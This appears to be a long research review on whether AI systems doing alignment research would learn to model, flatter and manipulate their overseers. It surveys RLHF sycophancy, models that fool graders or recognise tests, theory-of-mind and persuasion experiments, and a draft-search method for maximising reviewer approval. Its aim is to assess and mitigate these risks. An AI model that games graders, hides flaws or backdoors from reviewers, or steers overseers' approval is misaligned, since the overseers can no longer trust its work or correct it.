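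The model also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The word appeared in 0.72% of replies without the heart reward and 2.8% with the reward at its highest weight, sometimes when the user gave no sign of leaving. This misled nobody about a fact, but it shows how superficial a successful strategy can be. The model learned when users tend to leave hearts and didn't need to understand why they do.

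### When agreeing pays

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. In an idealized form of RLHF, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(*βr*), where *r* is its reward and *β* is the strength of the training.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and agreeing earns 1 point more reward. With *β* = 1, agreeing gets a weight of 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, compared with 0.8 for correcting, so the model now agrees about 40% of the time. With *β* = 2, it agrees about 65% of the time. The calculation uses only the rewards and the model's earlier behavior, so it would give the same result if the model knew nothing about its graders or their reasons.

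A majority preference for agreement among graders doesn't always produce this effect. Suppose graders compare ten pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair agrees with a mistake and the other corrects it. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The usual reward model uses the log odds of these choices, which are about +0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. The average is slightly below zero, so the reward favors correction overall. Graders who almost always reject a few bad answers can therefore offset a mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

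Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is using questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers led to more agreement as the number of answers increased. On the rest, where correcting answers scored higher, it led to less agreement, so optimizing for the reward made the model more truthful.

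Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asks a question also grades the answer, since that person may believe the question's mistaken premise. Automated alignment research could easily work this way, with one team choosing a research question and then judging what the AI found.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models are asked to think again, as an overseer might do to catch errors, they take the request as evidence that their first answer was wrong. The paper suggests that they learned this from RLHF, but it infers this from their behavior and doesn't examine their internals. If the inference is right, a model may abandon a correct finding when a mistaken reviewer questions it, and this will look to the reviewer like a successful correction.

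### What the models had to know about their graders

These results support the grading route but not the third premise, that the AI needs an overseer model. The programming model exploited typical evaluators' tendency to test simple inputs. Meta's chatbot exploited a general habit of its users. The model that learned to go by a user's favorite color came closest to treating graders as individuals, and it needed only one clue about each. None of the models had to deliberately persuade a particular person.

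Models can also have beliefs about when overseers are checking them. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. A model could do this by noticing that a scenario looks artificial, without predicting what any reviewer will miss. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could mislead its overseers while knowing very little about them.

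Keeping models away from alignment as a subject wouldn't prevent any of this, because they learned to mislead people while answering reading questions, writing programs, selling products and booking tickets. Developers would do more by changing what they reward, as Wen and colleagues did when they trained on true correctness. They could do this because each program came with a full set of tests, which much alignment research lacks.

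All of the models were pretrained on human text, so the experiments can't rule out that they had a richer understanding of their graders. The experiments also don't show that superficial strategies would work on the people who matter most. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators ten minutes at most, but a specialist who spent a week on a program would try more than a few simple inputs. An AI might need to know much more about such a specialist to get a flawed result approved.

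But developers can't easily train on judgments that careful. The Chatbot Arena reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons. If each took the 12 hours that Leike gives for reviewing a NeurIPS paper, the full set would take more than 460,000 hours, or over 200 years of full-time work for one person. Developers will probably rely on quicker judgments for most of the training, and simple strategies have already fooled graders who made such judgments.

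## What language-model pretraining teaches about people

Every model in those experiments had trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone graded its answers. Some researchers think this training alone gives an AI a model of people, whatever developers later use the AI for. If they are right, it matters less whether alignment research requires such a model, because any AI likely to do the research already has one.

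Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word. People wrote most of the training text, and their beliefs and aims affected which words they chose. The argument is that a model that infers those beliefs and aims will therefore predict the text better than one that doesn't.

### What it is worth to know the author

Suppose a collection of documents has two equally common kinds of author. Where either "kids" or "children" would fit, one kind writes "kids" 90% of the time and the other 10%. The usual measure of a prediction's loss is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Without information about the author, a model can do no better than give each word 50%, for a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that has identified the kind of author gives the favored word 90%. Its loss is 0.15 bits when the author uses that word and 3.32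 bits when the author uses the other, for an average of about 0.47 bits.

Nobody tells the model which kind of author wrote a document, but it can infer this from the author's word choices. After one "kids", the odds are 9 to 1 that the author prefers that word, and after two they are 81 to 1. With only two kinds of author, not knowing the kind at the start adds at most 1 bit to the model's total loss on average. Over 100 such choices, a model that infers the author therefore has an average total loss of at most about 48 bits, compared with 100 bits for a model that doesn't.

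Almost none of this requires understanding authors. A model could get the full benefit by counting how often each word has appeared so far, without representing that someone wrote the document. The count would still be a human model in the sense used here, because it predicts what a person will do. The calculation shows that pretraining rewards some kind of human model, but not how rich that model will be.

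*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested whether a small network would learn to represent the writers of its training text. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements its author believed. Andreas trained the network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A simple classifier could then identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he started the network in the average state for one kind of author, 89% of what it wrote matched that kind's beliefs. The network had therefore learned to represent its authors, and what it wrote depended on that representation.

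Real text is messier, but Andreas cites earlier research with similar results. A 2017 experiment trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units learned to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted whether ratings were favorable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. In another experiment, language models answered questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no information about the questions, so the models apparently adjusted to the sort of person who seemed to be answering.

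Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial versions of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. He describes the representations in these experiments as narrow slices that are useful for specific tasks.

### Predicting a mistake and making one

Pretraining text also contains people's mistakes. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) points out that a language model is trained to predict human errors, which is different from making them. Someone can misread a contract without knowing it, but an outsider who can predict which clause he will misread must know him quite well. Yudkowsky compares this outsider to an actress who plays the man and reproduces his errors accurately, which doesn't imply that she is as error-prone as he is.

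Human text contains mistaken proofs, careless reviews and confident misunderstandings, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them. This is the part of the pretraining argument most relevant to overseers, because a model of an overseer has to predict where that particular person will go wrong.

Yudkowsky also claims that predicting human text is harder than being a human. Several commenters disputed this. One objected that being a human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people do it better. But even a critic who called the reasoning invalid agreed that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

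Rewarding a model for an ability doesn't guarantee that the model will acquire it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. A model that could factor large numbers would predict this page better, but he says GPT obviously won't learn to do so. Pretraining likewise rewards a model for knowing which clause a particular person will misread, and current models may be far from able to do this.

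### Tests of theory of mind

Psychologists have long tested children's theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or knows, including when that person is mistaken. In a typical test, a character finds a bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. If a child says the character expects popcorn, the child has failed to separate her own knowledge from the character's belief.

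The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave tests like this to 11 language models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski suggested that the ability may have emerged as a by-product of training, which is what we would expect if the pretraining argument is right.

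Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied in 2023 by making small changes to the tests. In one version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but answered the changed one as if the bag were still opaque. This suggests that it had learned how such stories usually go rather than how seeing leads to believing. But GPT-3.5 was an earlier, weaker model than GPT-4, so its failures don't show that every high score has the same explanation.

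Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used a broader set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognizing indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection, but did poorly at recognizing when someone had said something tactless by accident. That was the only test on which Meta's LLaMA2 did better than people. They then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the relevant fact. The results suggested that LLaMA2 had scored well by defaulting to the answer that the speaker didn't know, which happened to be right, and that GPT-4 could make the inference but avoided committing to a conclusion. A model's score on such a test can therefore overstate or understate its ability.

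Simple false-belief tests no longer distinguish between the best models. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated the probability that a character would look for an object in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave close to 100% to the place where the character believed the object was, and 0% to its actual location. Human adults do worse, because knowing the true location makes them think the character is more likely to look there, so GPT-5's answers would poorly predict people's. To exploit this bias in a reviewer, an AI would have to represent the mistake as well as the right answer, and the experiment didn't test for that.

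Language models still struggle with harder tests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four people watched someone move the cake, and knew that the others were watching, that one event is enough to answer the question, even though it has four levels. The researchers found that only 2.5% of the fourth-level questions in an earlier benchmark depended on four different events. They wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event, and asked models to answer without extended reasoning.

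| Percentage correct | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 |
| 20 people | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 |

The people answered questions about only three of the stories and couldn't reread them, so the table doesn't show that models are better than people at this. With extended reasoning, the four models averaged 60.5% at the fourth level. On a set of 900 questions that included some easier ones, letting the models choose from seven answers raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34.0% to 92.4% but barely changed GPT-6 Sol's.

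Low scores at the fourth level give overseers little reassurance, because misleading a reviewer rarely takes four levels. An AI that hides a backdoor in training code has to predict that the reviewer will think the code is safe, which takes one level. It might also have to predict whether the reviewer thinks the AI knows about the backdoor, which takes two.

### From answering questions to predicting behavior

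Theory-of-mind tests mostly ask what someone believes, but manipulation depends on predicting what the person will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recognized characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time, worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Such a model might state correctly that a shopper can't see the mold inside a sealed package, then wrongly predict that she will put the package back.

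Larger models can act on their predictions, at least in simple games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models in two games against computer algorithms. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The algorithm played the employer and anticipated how the employee would react to its past choices. GPT-5's earnings were similar to those of the 67 human players. In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, the algorithms reasoned to three different depths. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three and did better as its opponents reasoned more deeply, while people did slightly worse.

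GPT-5 had to infer each opponent's strategy only from the choices that opponent had made so far. This is closer to modeling a particular overseer than answering questions about a story involving a bag of popcorn. But each opponent was an algorithm that followed a fixed rule in a game with two or three moves. A human reviewer who gets tired, changes her mind or asks a colleague is much harder to predict.

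### What models infer about their users

Ordinary text reveals things its author didn't mean to disclose. A comment about waiting to make a hook turn, for example, suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left lane. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by asking language models to infer attributes such as location, income and sex from comments in real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the models were far cheaper and faster than people doing the same job.

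Those models were asked to guess, but Yida Chen and colleagues, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), looked for information about users that a chatbot represents without being asked. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an open chatbot from Meta and could read off its estimate of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. When they changed the estimate, the chatbot's answers changed to suit the new user. This is the same kind of evidence that Andreas collected for authors, but about the person the system is talking to.

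Researchers have also found that language models represent what a character believes separately from what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which simple classifiers could identify both from the internal activity of two models with about 7 billion parameters each. In a story where someone moves a boy's chocolate to a different cupboard while he is out, a model would represent both where he thinks the chocolate is and where it really is. An AI system would need something like this separation to exploit a reviewer's mistake or to correct it.

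None of these experiments measured whether a model represents which errors its user will overlook. Age and education are fairly crude evidence of a reviewer's judgment. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model with no useful notes about its users could partly tell during a conversation which users were easy to influence, and it treated those users worse.

### Typical readers and particular reviewers

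The objection that models rely on surface patterns is a good reason not to call a test score "theory of mind". It is a weaker reason to think that models won't mislead their overseers, because superficial strategies were enough to mislead graders in the experiments on training for approval. A reviewer who approves a flawed study makes the same mistake whether the AI understood her or relied on a regularity in how reviewers behave. The objection does suggest that an AI relying on such regularities might fail when the situation changes, as GPT-3.5 did with the transparent bag, and overseers could try changing how they review to exploit this.

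Another objection is that pretraining teaches a model about typical writers, not about the people who will oversee it. Text also provides only limited evidence of overseers' blind spots, since a reviewer who misses an error writes nothing about it. Some missed errors do enter the public record later, when someone else fixes code that reviewers approved or a journal corrects a paper it published. A model trained on enough of these cases could learn which mistakes reviewers in general tend to miss.

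Pretraining puts little pressure on a model to learn about any particular reviewer. If someone has published a million words and the training text contains 10 trillion, her writing is one word in 10 million, so predicting it better hardly changes the model's average score. Some alignment researchers have written a great deal under their own names, so a model may know their opinions well. But their essays don't show which parts of a safety report the researchers skip, and most of the employees who check an AI company's research have probably published much less.

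However, the model can use pretraining to learn what kinds of people there are, then use a small amount of new evidence to work out which kind a particular reviewer is. In the example of "kids" and "children", two words were enough to give odds of 81 to 1 because there were only two kinds of author. Picking out one of 1,000 equally common kinds takes about 10 bits of information. If each of a reviewer's decisions were as informative as those word choices, which provide at most 0.53 bits each, an AI would need at least 19 decisions. Real decisions are probably less informative, and reviewers don't fall into 1,000 distinct kinds. Still, the calculation suggests that an AI which already knows a lot about people in general might need only dozens or hundreds of a reviewer's decisions. An automated researcher that submits work to the same team every day could collect that many fairly quickly.

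So pretraining supplies most of the general knowledge that would make an overseer model quick to build, but it doesn't supply the model itself, and the third premise remains unproven.

### Would a different task help?

Suppose a company could assign a pretrained language model to either alignment research or chip design. The system would have the same knowledge of people in both jobs. If the pretraining argument is right, the second premise of the argument about automated alignment research is true of this system in the sense that it has a model of humans, but that model comes from pretraining rather than from the research. Carlsmith likewise expects the most capable systems to have encountered human psychology in training, whatever work they do.

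This greatly weakens the subject-matter route as a reason to keep AI away from alignment research in particular. Developers who want a system that knows little about people would have to change what it learns, for instance by filtering its training data. The grading route is unaffected, because it concerns what people reward a system for doing with its knowledge.

The choice of task could still make some difference. A system that studies human supervision might get access to records of how individual overseers judge, which a system that designs chips wouldn't need. The task might also bring out abilities a model doesn't normally use. When Saxena and colleagues reminded Llama of a character's mental state, its accuracy at predicting behavior rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. Their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from knowledge the model already had. But a system studying reviewers'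 mistakes would keep encountering such reminders, which would be rare in chip research. Developers could test this by measuring how well a system predicts reviewers' errors before and after a few months on each job.

### Understanding human values and caring about them

A language model's knowledge of people may also help with alignment. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of the alignment problem easier than MIRI had expected. MIRI had heavily emphasized how hard it is to specify a function that separates outcomes people value from outcomes they don't. GPT-4 seemed able to make many such judgments when asked, and developers could use those judgments directly. Barnett added that he didn't think MIRI had ever expected advanced AI to be incapable of understanding human values.

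Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that only the second had ever been the hard part. He said that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict something as simple as whether a person will give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He compared better predictions of human values to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. A working machine might well contain them, but their absence was never what stopped people from building one.

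Other participants debated how useful GPT-4's knowledge was. Those on Barnett's side argued that a short piece of code could now tell an AI to ask GPT what is good, so developers no longer had to write human values down. Someone replied that code telling an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short. The counterargument was that a person on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could use everything the system knows. This seems right, but it explains only how an AI could get good advice about human values, not why it would follow that advice.

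Another participant argued that what matters is how hard the right goal is to specify compared with the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specifying "do what people value" takes 1,000 bits for a system that knows little about the world, and "look aligned until nobody is checking" takes 900. For a system that knows a great deal, the figures might fall to 50 and 40, but training that favors simpler goals would still produce the wrong one. Nobody knows which goal is simpler, so the argument shows only that better knowledge of people needn't help.

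The distinction between predicting and preferring is also harder to apply to a language model than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. One participant asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them in any sense. Developers can train such models to behave better, and this might change what the models are trying to do. A model's answers alone can't show whether it shares human preferences or only predicts them, just as the 1,000 training scenes couldn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

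In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith agrees that an AI can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but he thinks that learning the concept early in training makes it more likely to shape the AI's motives later. He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't have made people care directly about the spread of their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model already has concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness before developers begin to train its behavior.

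Carlsmith's point also applies to less welcome concepts. Human text has many examples of people saying what their boss, examiner or customer wants to hear, so a pretrained model presumably learns the concept of pleasing a reviewer about as early as the concept of honesty. If graders can't tell honest answers from answers meant to please them, their ratings will reward either kind.

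## Predicting people and persuading them

A model that has learned only to predict text isn't trying to please anyone, even if it contains a lot of information about what pleases people. According to the fourth premise of the argument about automated alignment research, an AI that models its overseers would still gain the capacity to manipulate them. Whether that is true depends on what an AI needs, besides accurate predictions, to manipulate people.

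### What turns a predictor into a persuader

Suppose a program reads a draft safety report and estimates the probability that a particular reviewer will approve it. The program alone doesn't persuade anyone. But someone could have a language model write 99 drafts, run the program on each, and send the reviewer the draft with the highest estimate. This procedure adds a search over drafts and a target response, which here is approval. Neither addition contains knowledge of people, and a programmer could write both in an afternoon.

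If the estimates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, a single draft's estimate averages 0.5. The estimates for nine drafts divide that range into ten gaps of equal average size, so the best of the nine averages 0.9. In general, the best of *N* drafts averages *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 0.99 for 99 drafts. The gain depends on how much the estimates differ. If every estimate fell between 0.45 and 0.55, the best of 99 would average only 0.549.

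The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the predictor stays accurate when someone searches for high estimates. Suppose one draft in 100 has some oddity, such as an unusual heading, that makes the predictor estimate the chance of approval as 1 when it is really 0.2. With nine drafts, the search picks an odd one about 9% of the time, and real approval averages 0.84. With 99 drafts, it picks an odd one 63% of the time, and real approval averages 0.49, no better than sending the first draft written, because the larger search more often finds the predictor's mistakes than the reviewer's. The persuader can fix this by retraining the predictor on the reviewer's actual decisions, if it can see them.

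Automated alignment research would probably involve a search for ideas that people approve of, even if nobody wanted to persuade anyone. No team could read the million machine-written ideas that Leike imagined. If a program chooses which ones the team sees by predicting its opinions, the idea it ranks highest may be one whose errors the team tends to overlook.

### How well models predict choices and opinions

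The danger of the search depends on how good the predictors are. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on the results of 160 psychology experiments. The data contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, in tasks such as deciding which of two slot machines to play. Fine-tuning increased the number of parameters by only 0.15% and took about five days on one graphics processor.

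Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and measured how much probability each model assigned to those participants' choices. The typical probability, converted from logarithmic scores, was about 64% for Centaur, 56% for the original Llama and 57% for the specialized models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks. In a new experiment with three slot machines, a number missing from its training data, Centaur's typical probability was 66%, compared with 38% for the psychologists' model.

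Centaur seems to have learned something specific to people. In a set of economic games, it predicted human responses correctly 64% of the time, but those of an artificial agent with matching statistics only 35% of the time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cautions that regularities hidden in the dataset may account for part of its success, though a persuader could exploit those too. A greater limitation is that most of these people were playing simple games whose rules the experimenters had fixed, and nobody was arguing with them.

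Centaur predicts what participants in general will do. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict particular individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received information about one participant at a time and tried to answer 150 of the survey questions as that person would, without seeing their answers to those questions.

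| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often express such results as a share of how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites 85% for interview-based simulations. By that measure, the best simulation in the table reaches 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75%. Knowing a person well adds about 12 percentage points over knowing only demographic facts, and a small amount of information provides most of that benefit. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4%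 to 67.1%.

The simulations did worse with decisions about money. In five economic games with real stakes, the interviews and surveys didn't make predictions more accurate, and no simulation predicted people's choices more closely than the sample average did. The simulated people behaved too much like someone trying to maximize earnings. A reviewer's approval has consequences, so it may resemble these decisions more than it resembles a survey answer.

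A persuader mainly needs to know how changing a message will change the response, and Park and colleagues tested something similar with five published experiments. The best simulations overestimated the effects of the treatments by a median factor of 4.9, but they ranked the experiments fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. The ranking is enough to choose the best draft, because exaggerating every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the order. But five experiments are very few, and for the one whose treatment had no clear effect on people, the simulations based on demographics showed a positive effect and those based on surveys showed a negative one. A persuader who relied on either could choose a message that does nothing.

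### A predictor choosing the replies

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a predictor and added a search to it. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues.

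To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction. For two open models from Meta, choosing replies this way increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations made no reliable difference.

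For leading commercial models, choosing among replies added only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much, like the drafts whose estimates all fell between 0.45 and 0.55. They also note that every set of candidate replies came from a single set of instructions, so a wider search might have added more.

Information about the individual helped even less, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, education and party. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to a person's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction.

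### Against debate champions and canvassers

AI systems can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, the AI and human persuaders argued for positions on ten British policy issues.

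| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written instead. They improved by about 1 point, which could have been chance.

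In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for this charity for seven years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Whether the effect lasts may matter less for an overseer, who may have no chance to reverse the approval of a flawed system once the persuasion wears off.

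### Did better prediction bring more persuasion?

None of these experiments directly tested the link by ranking the same models on both how well they predict people and how well they persuade them. Adding a predictor did make open models more persuasive, which is the closest evidence and supports the fourth premise, though the effect on leading models was small.

Other results suggest that the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. In the 2026 experiments, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. A model that understood people much better than a debater does might have kept some of its lead by choosing its 50 words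 well. But these models had instructions to provide information, so the experiment doesn't show what they could do with 50 words and a record of the reader's past mistakes.

The results on personal tailoring are also evidence against the idea that knowing someone in detail makes a model great at persuading them. Park and colleagues predicted individuals much better when they used interviews, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that models given personal details were slightly more persuasive. But those details contained far less information than a two-hour interview, or than the record an AI doing research could build up of someone who regularly reviews its work, and each conversation was short.

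The evidence so far fits an AI that persuades by using a model of people in general. Tailoring to the individual added little, but that shouldn't be reassuring, because the AI systems were more persuasive than the experts without it.

### When persuasion is manipulation

Changing someone's mind with good evidence isn't manipulation. An automated researcher that found a real flaw in a safety test would have to persuade its overseers of it, and they should want it to succeed. Much of the persuasion in these experiments relied at least partly on good evidence. In the 2025 experiments, presenting facts was the most effective strategy, and 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate.

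But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, an average conversation contained 22.1 factual claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across all conditions.

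The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up facts, it became no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly couldn't tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the data fit several explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular person. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. If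 so, the models were exploiting a weakness in people's judgment, even when every claim was true.

A reviewer of AI-written research could have the same weakness. A report with 40 supporting observations might convince her more than one with five, even if all 40 rest on the same bad assumption. The AI wouldn't have to predict anything about her to benefit from this, and training on approval could teach it to write long lists.

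### Keeping prediction separate

Some researchers hope to get the benefits of prediction from systems that don't use it to pursue goals. The best-known proposal is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2025. It would explain observations and answer questions instead of acting in the world to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories that explain the data, another would use the theories to answer questions, and both would track uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to speed up research, including on AI safety, and as a guardrail for AI systems that do act.

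This proposal concerns the AI's disposition, in the sense used for the fourth premise. A Scientist AI that could estimate how likely a reviewer is to approve a draft would have no desire to get it approved. But it would still supply the hardest part of a persuader to build, which is the ability to predict the reviewer's response.

Developers could also leave out the search, so that the system never compares messages by their effect on people, but a user can add it back. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o into a predictor through a service that OpenAI sold to customers, then did the searching themselves. Limiting how many drafts a user may test would help only if the limit were very strict, because nine drafts are enough to reach 0.9 in the idealized example. Refusing questions about how a given person would react to a given text is more promising, but the system would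 have to recognize such questions in disguise, for example when a user asks which of two summaries is "clearer to a busy reader".

A forecast can also influence people without any search if they read it before they act. Suppose a system forecasts what share of a review board will approve a project, and the board's members tend to follow the forecast, so that 90% approve if it forecasts 90% and 10% approve if it forecasts 10%. Both forecasts would be perfectly accurate, so a system trained only for accuracy could give either one, and its forecast would decide whether the project is approved.

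Stuart Armstrong has proposed a remedy for systems that only answer questions. An automatic process hides a small, random share of the answers until the outcome is known, and developers score the system only on those. The system then gains nothing from influencing the board, because no one on the board reads the scored answers. However, if one forecast in 100 stays hidden, developers need 100 decisions to get one training example. The forecasts the board reads would also describe what the board would do if it had not seen them. That may be what the board wants to know, but the remedy doesn't stop anyone from running drafts through the forecaster.

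### Does good prediction need goals?

Another doubt about these proposals is whether a very good predictor could remain free of goals. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. Predicting people very well sometimes requires choosing what to think about, and those choices must serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity, so the part of the system that directs its attention would try to gain that control.

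Cohen and Hutter, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind, answer that this part of the system would have no reason to think it can affect the outside world, because everything it has done has changed only the computation that leads to a prediction. Two explanations fit that experience. In the first, its choices affect the computation and nothing else matters to it. In the second, they affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, other things. The second is much more complicated because it has to include how each possible choice would change the world, although the system has never observed such an effect. A system that prefers simple explanations should therefore settle on the first. They add that making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal, which gives the system less reason to seek power.

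They reply in a similar way to the worry that a system able to simulate a scheming person contains a schemer. To predict a fraudster's next email, a model may have to work out the fraudster's plan. But the model uses that plan only as an intermediate result in predicting the email. Something would still have to carry out the plan, and the argument for the worry leaves out what that would be.

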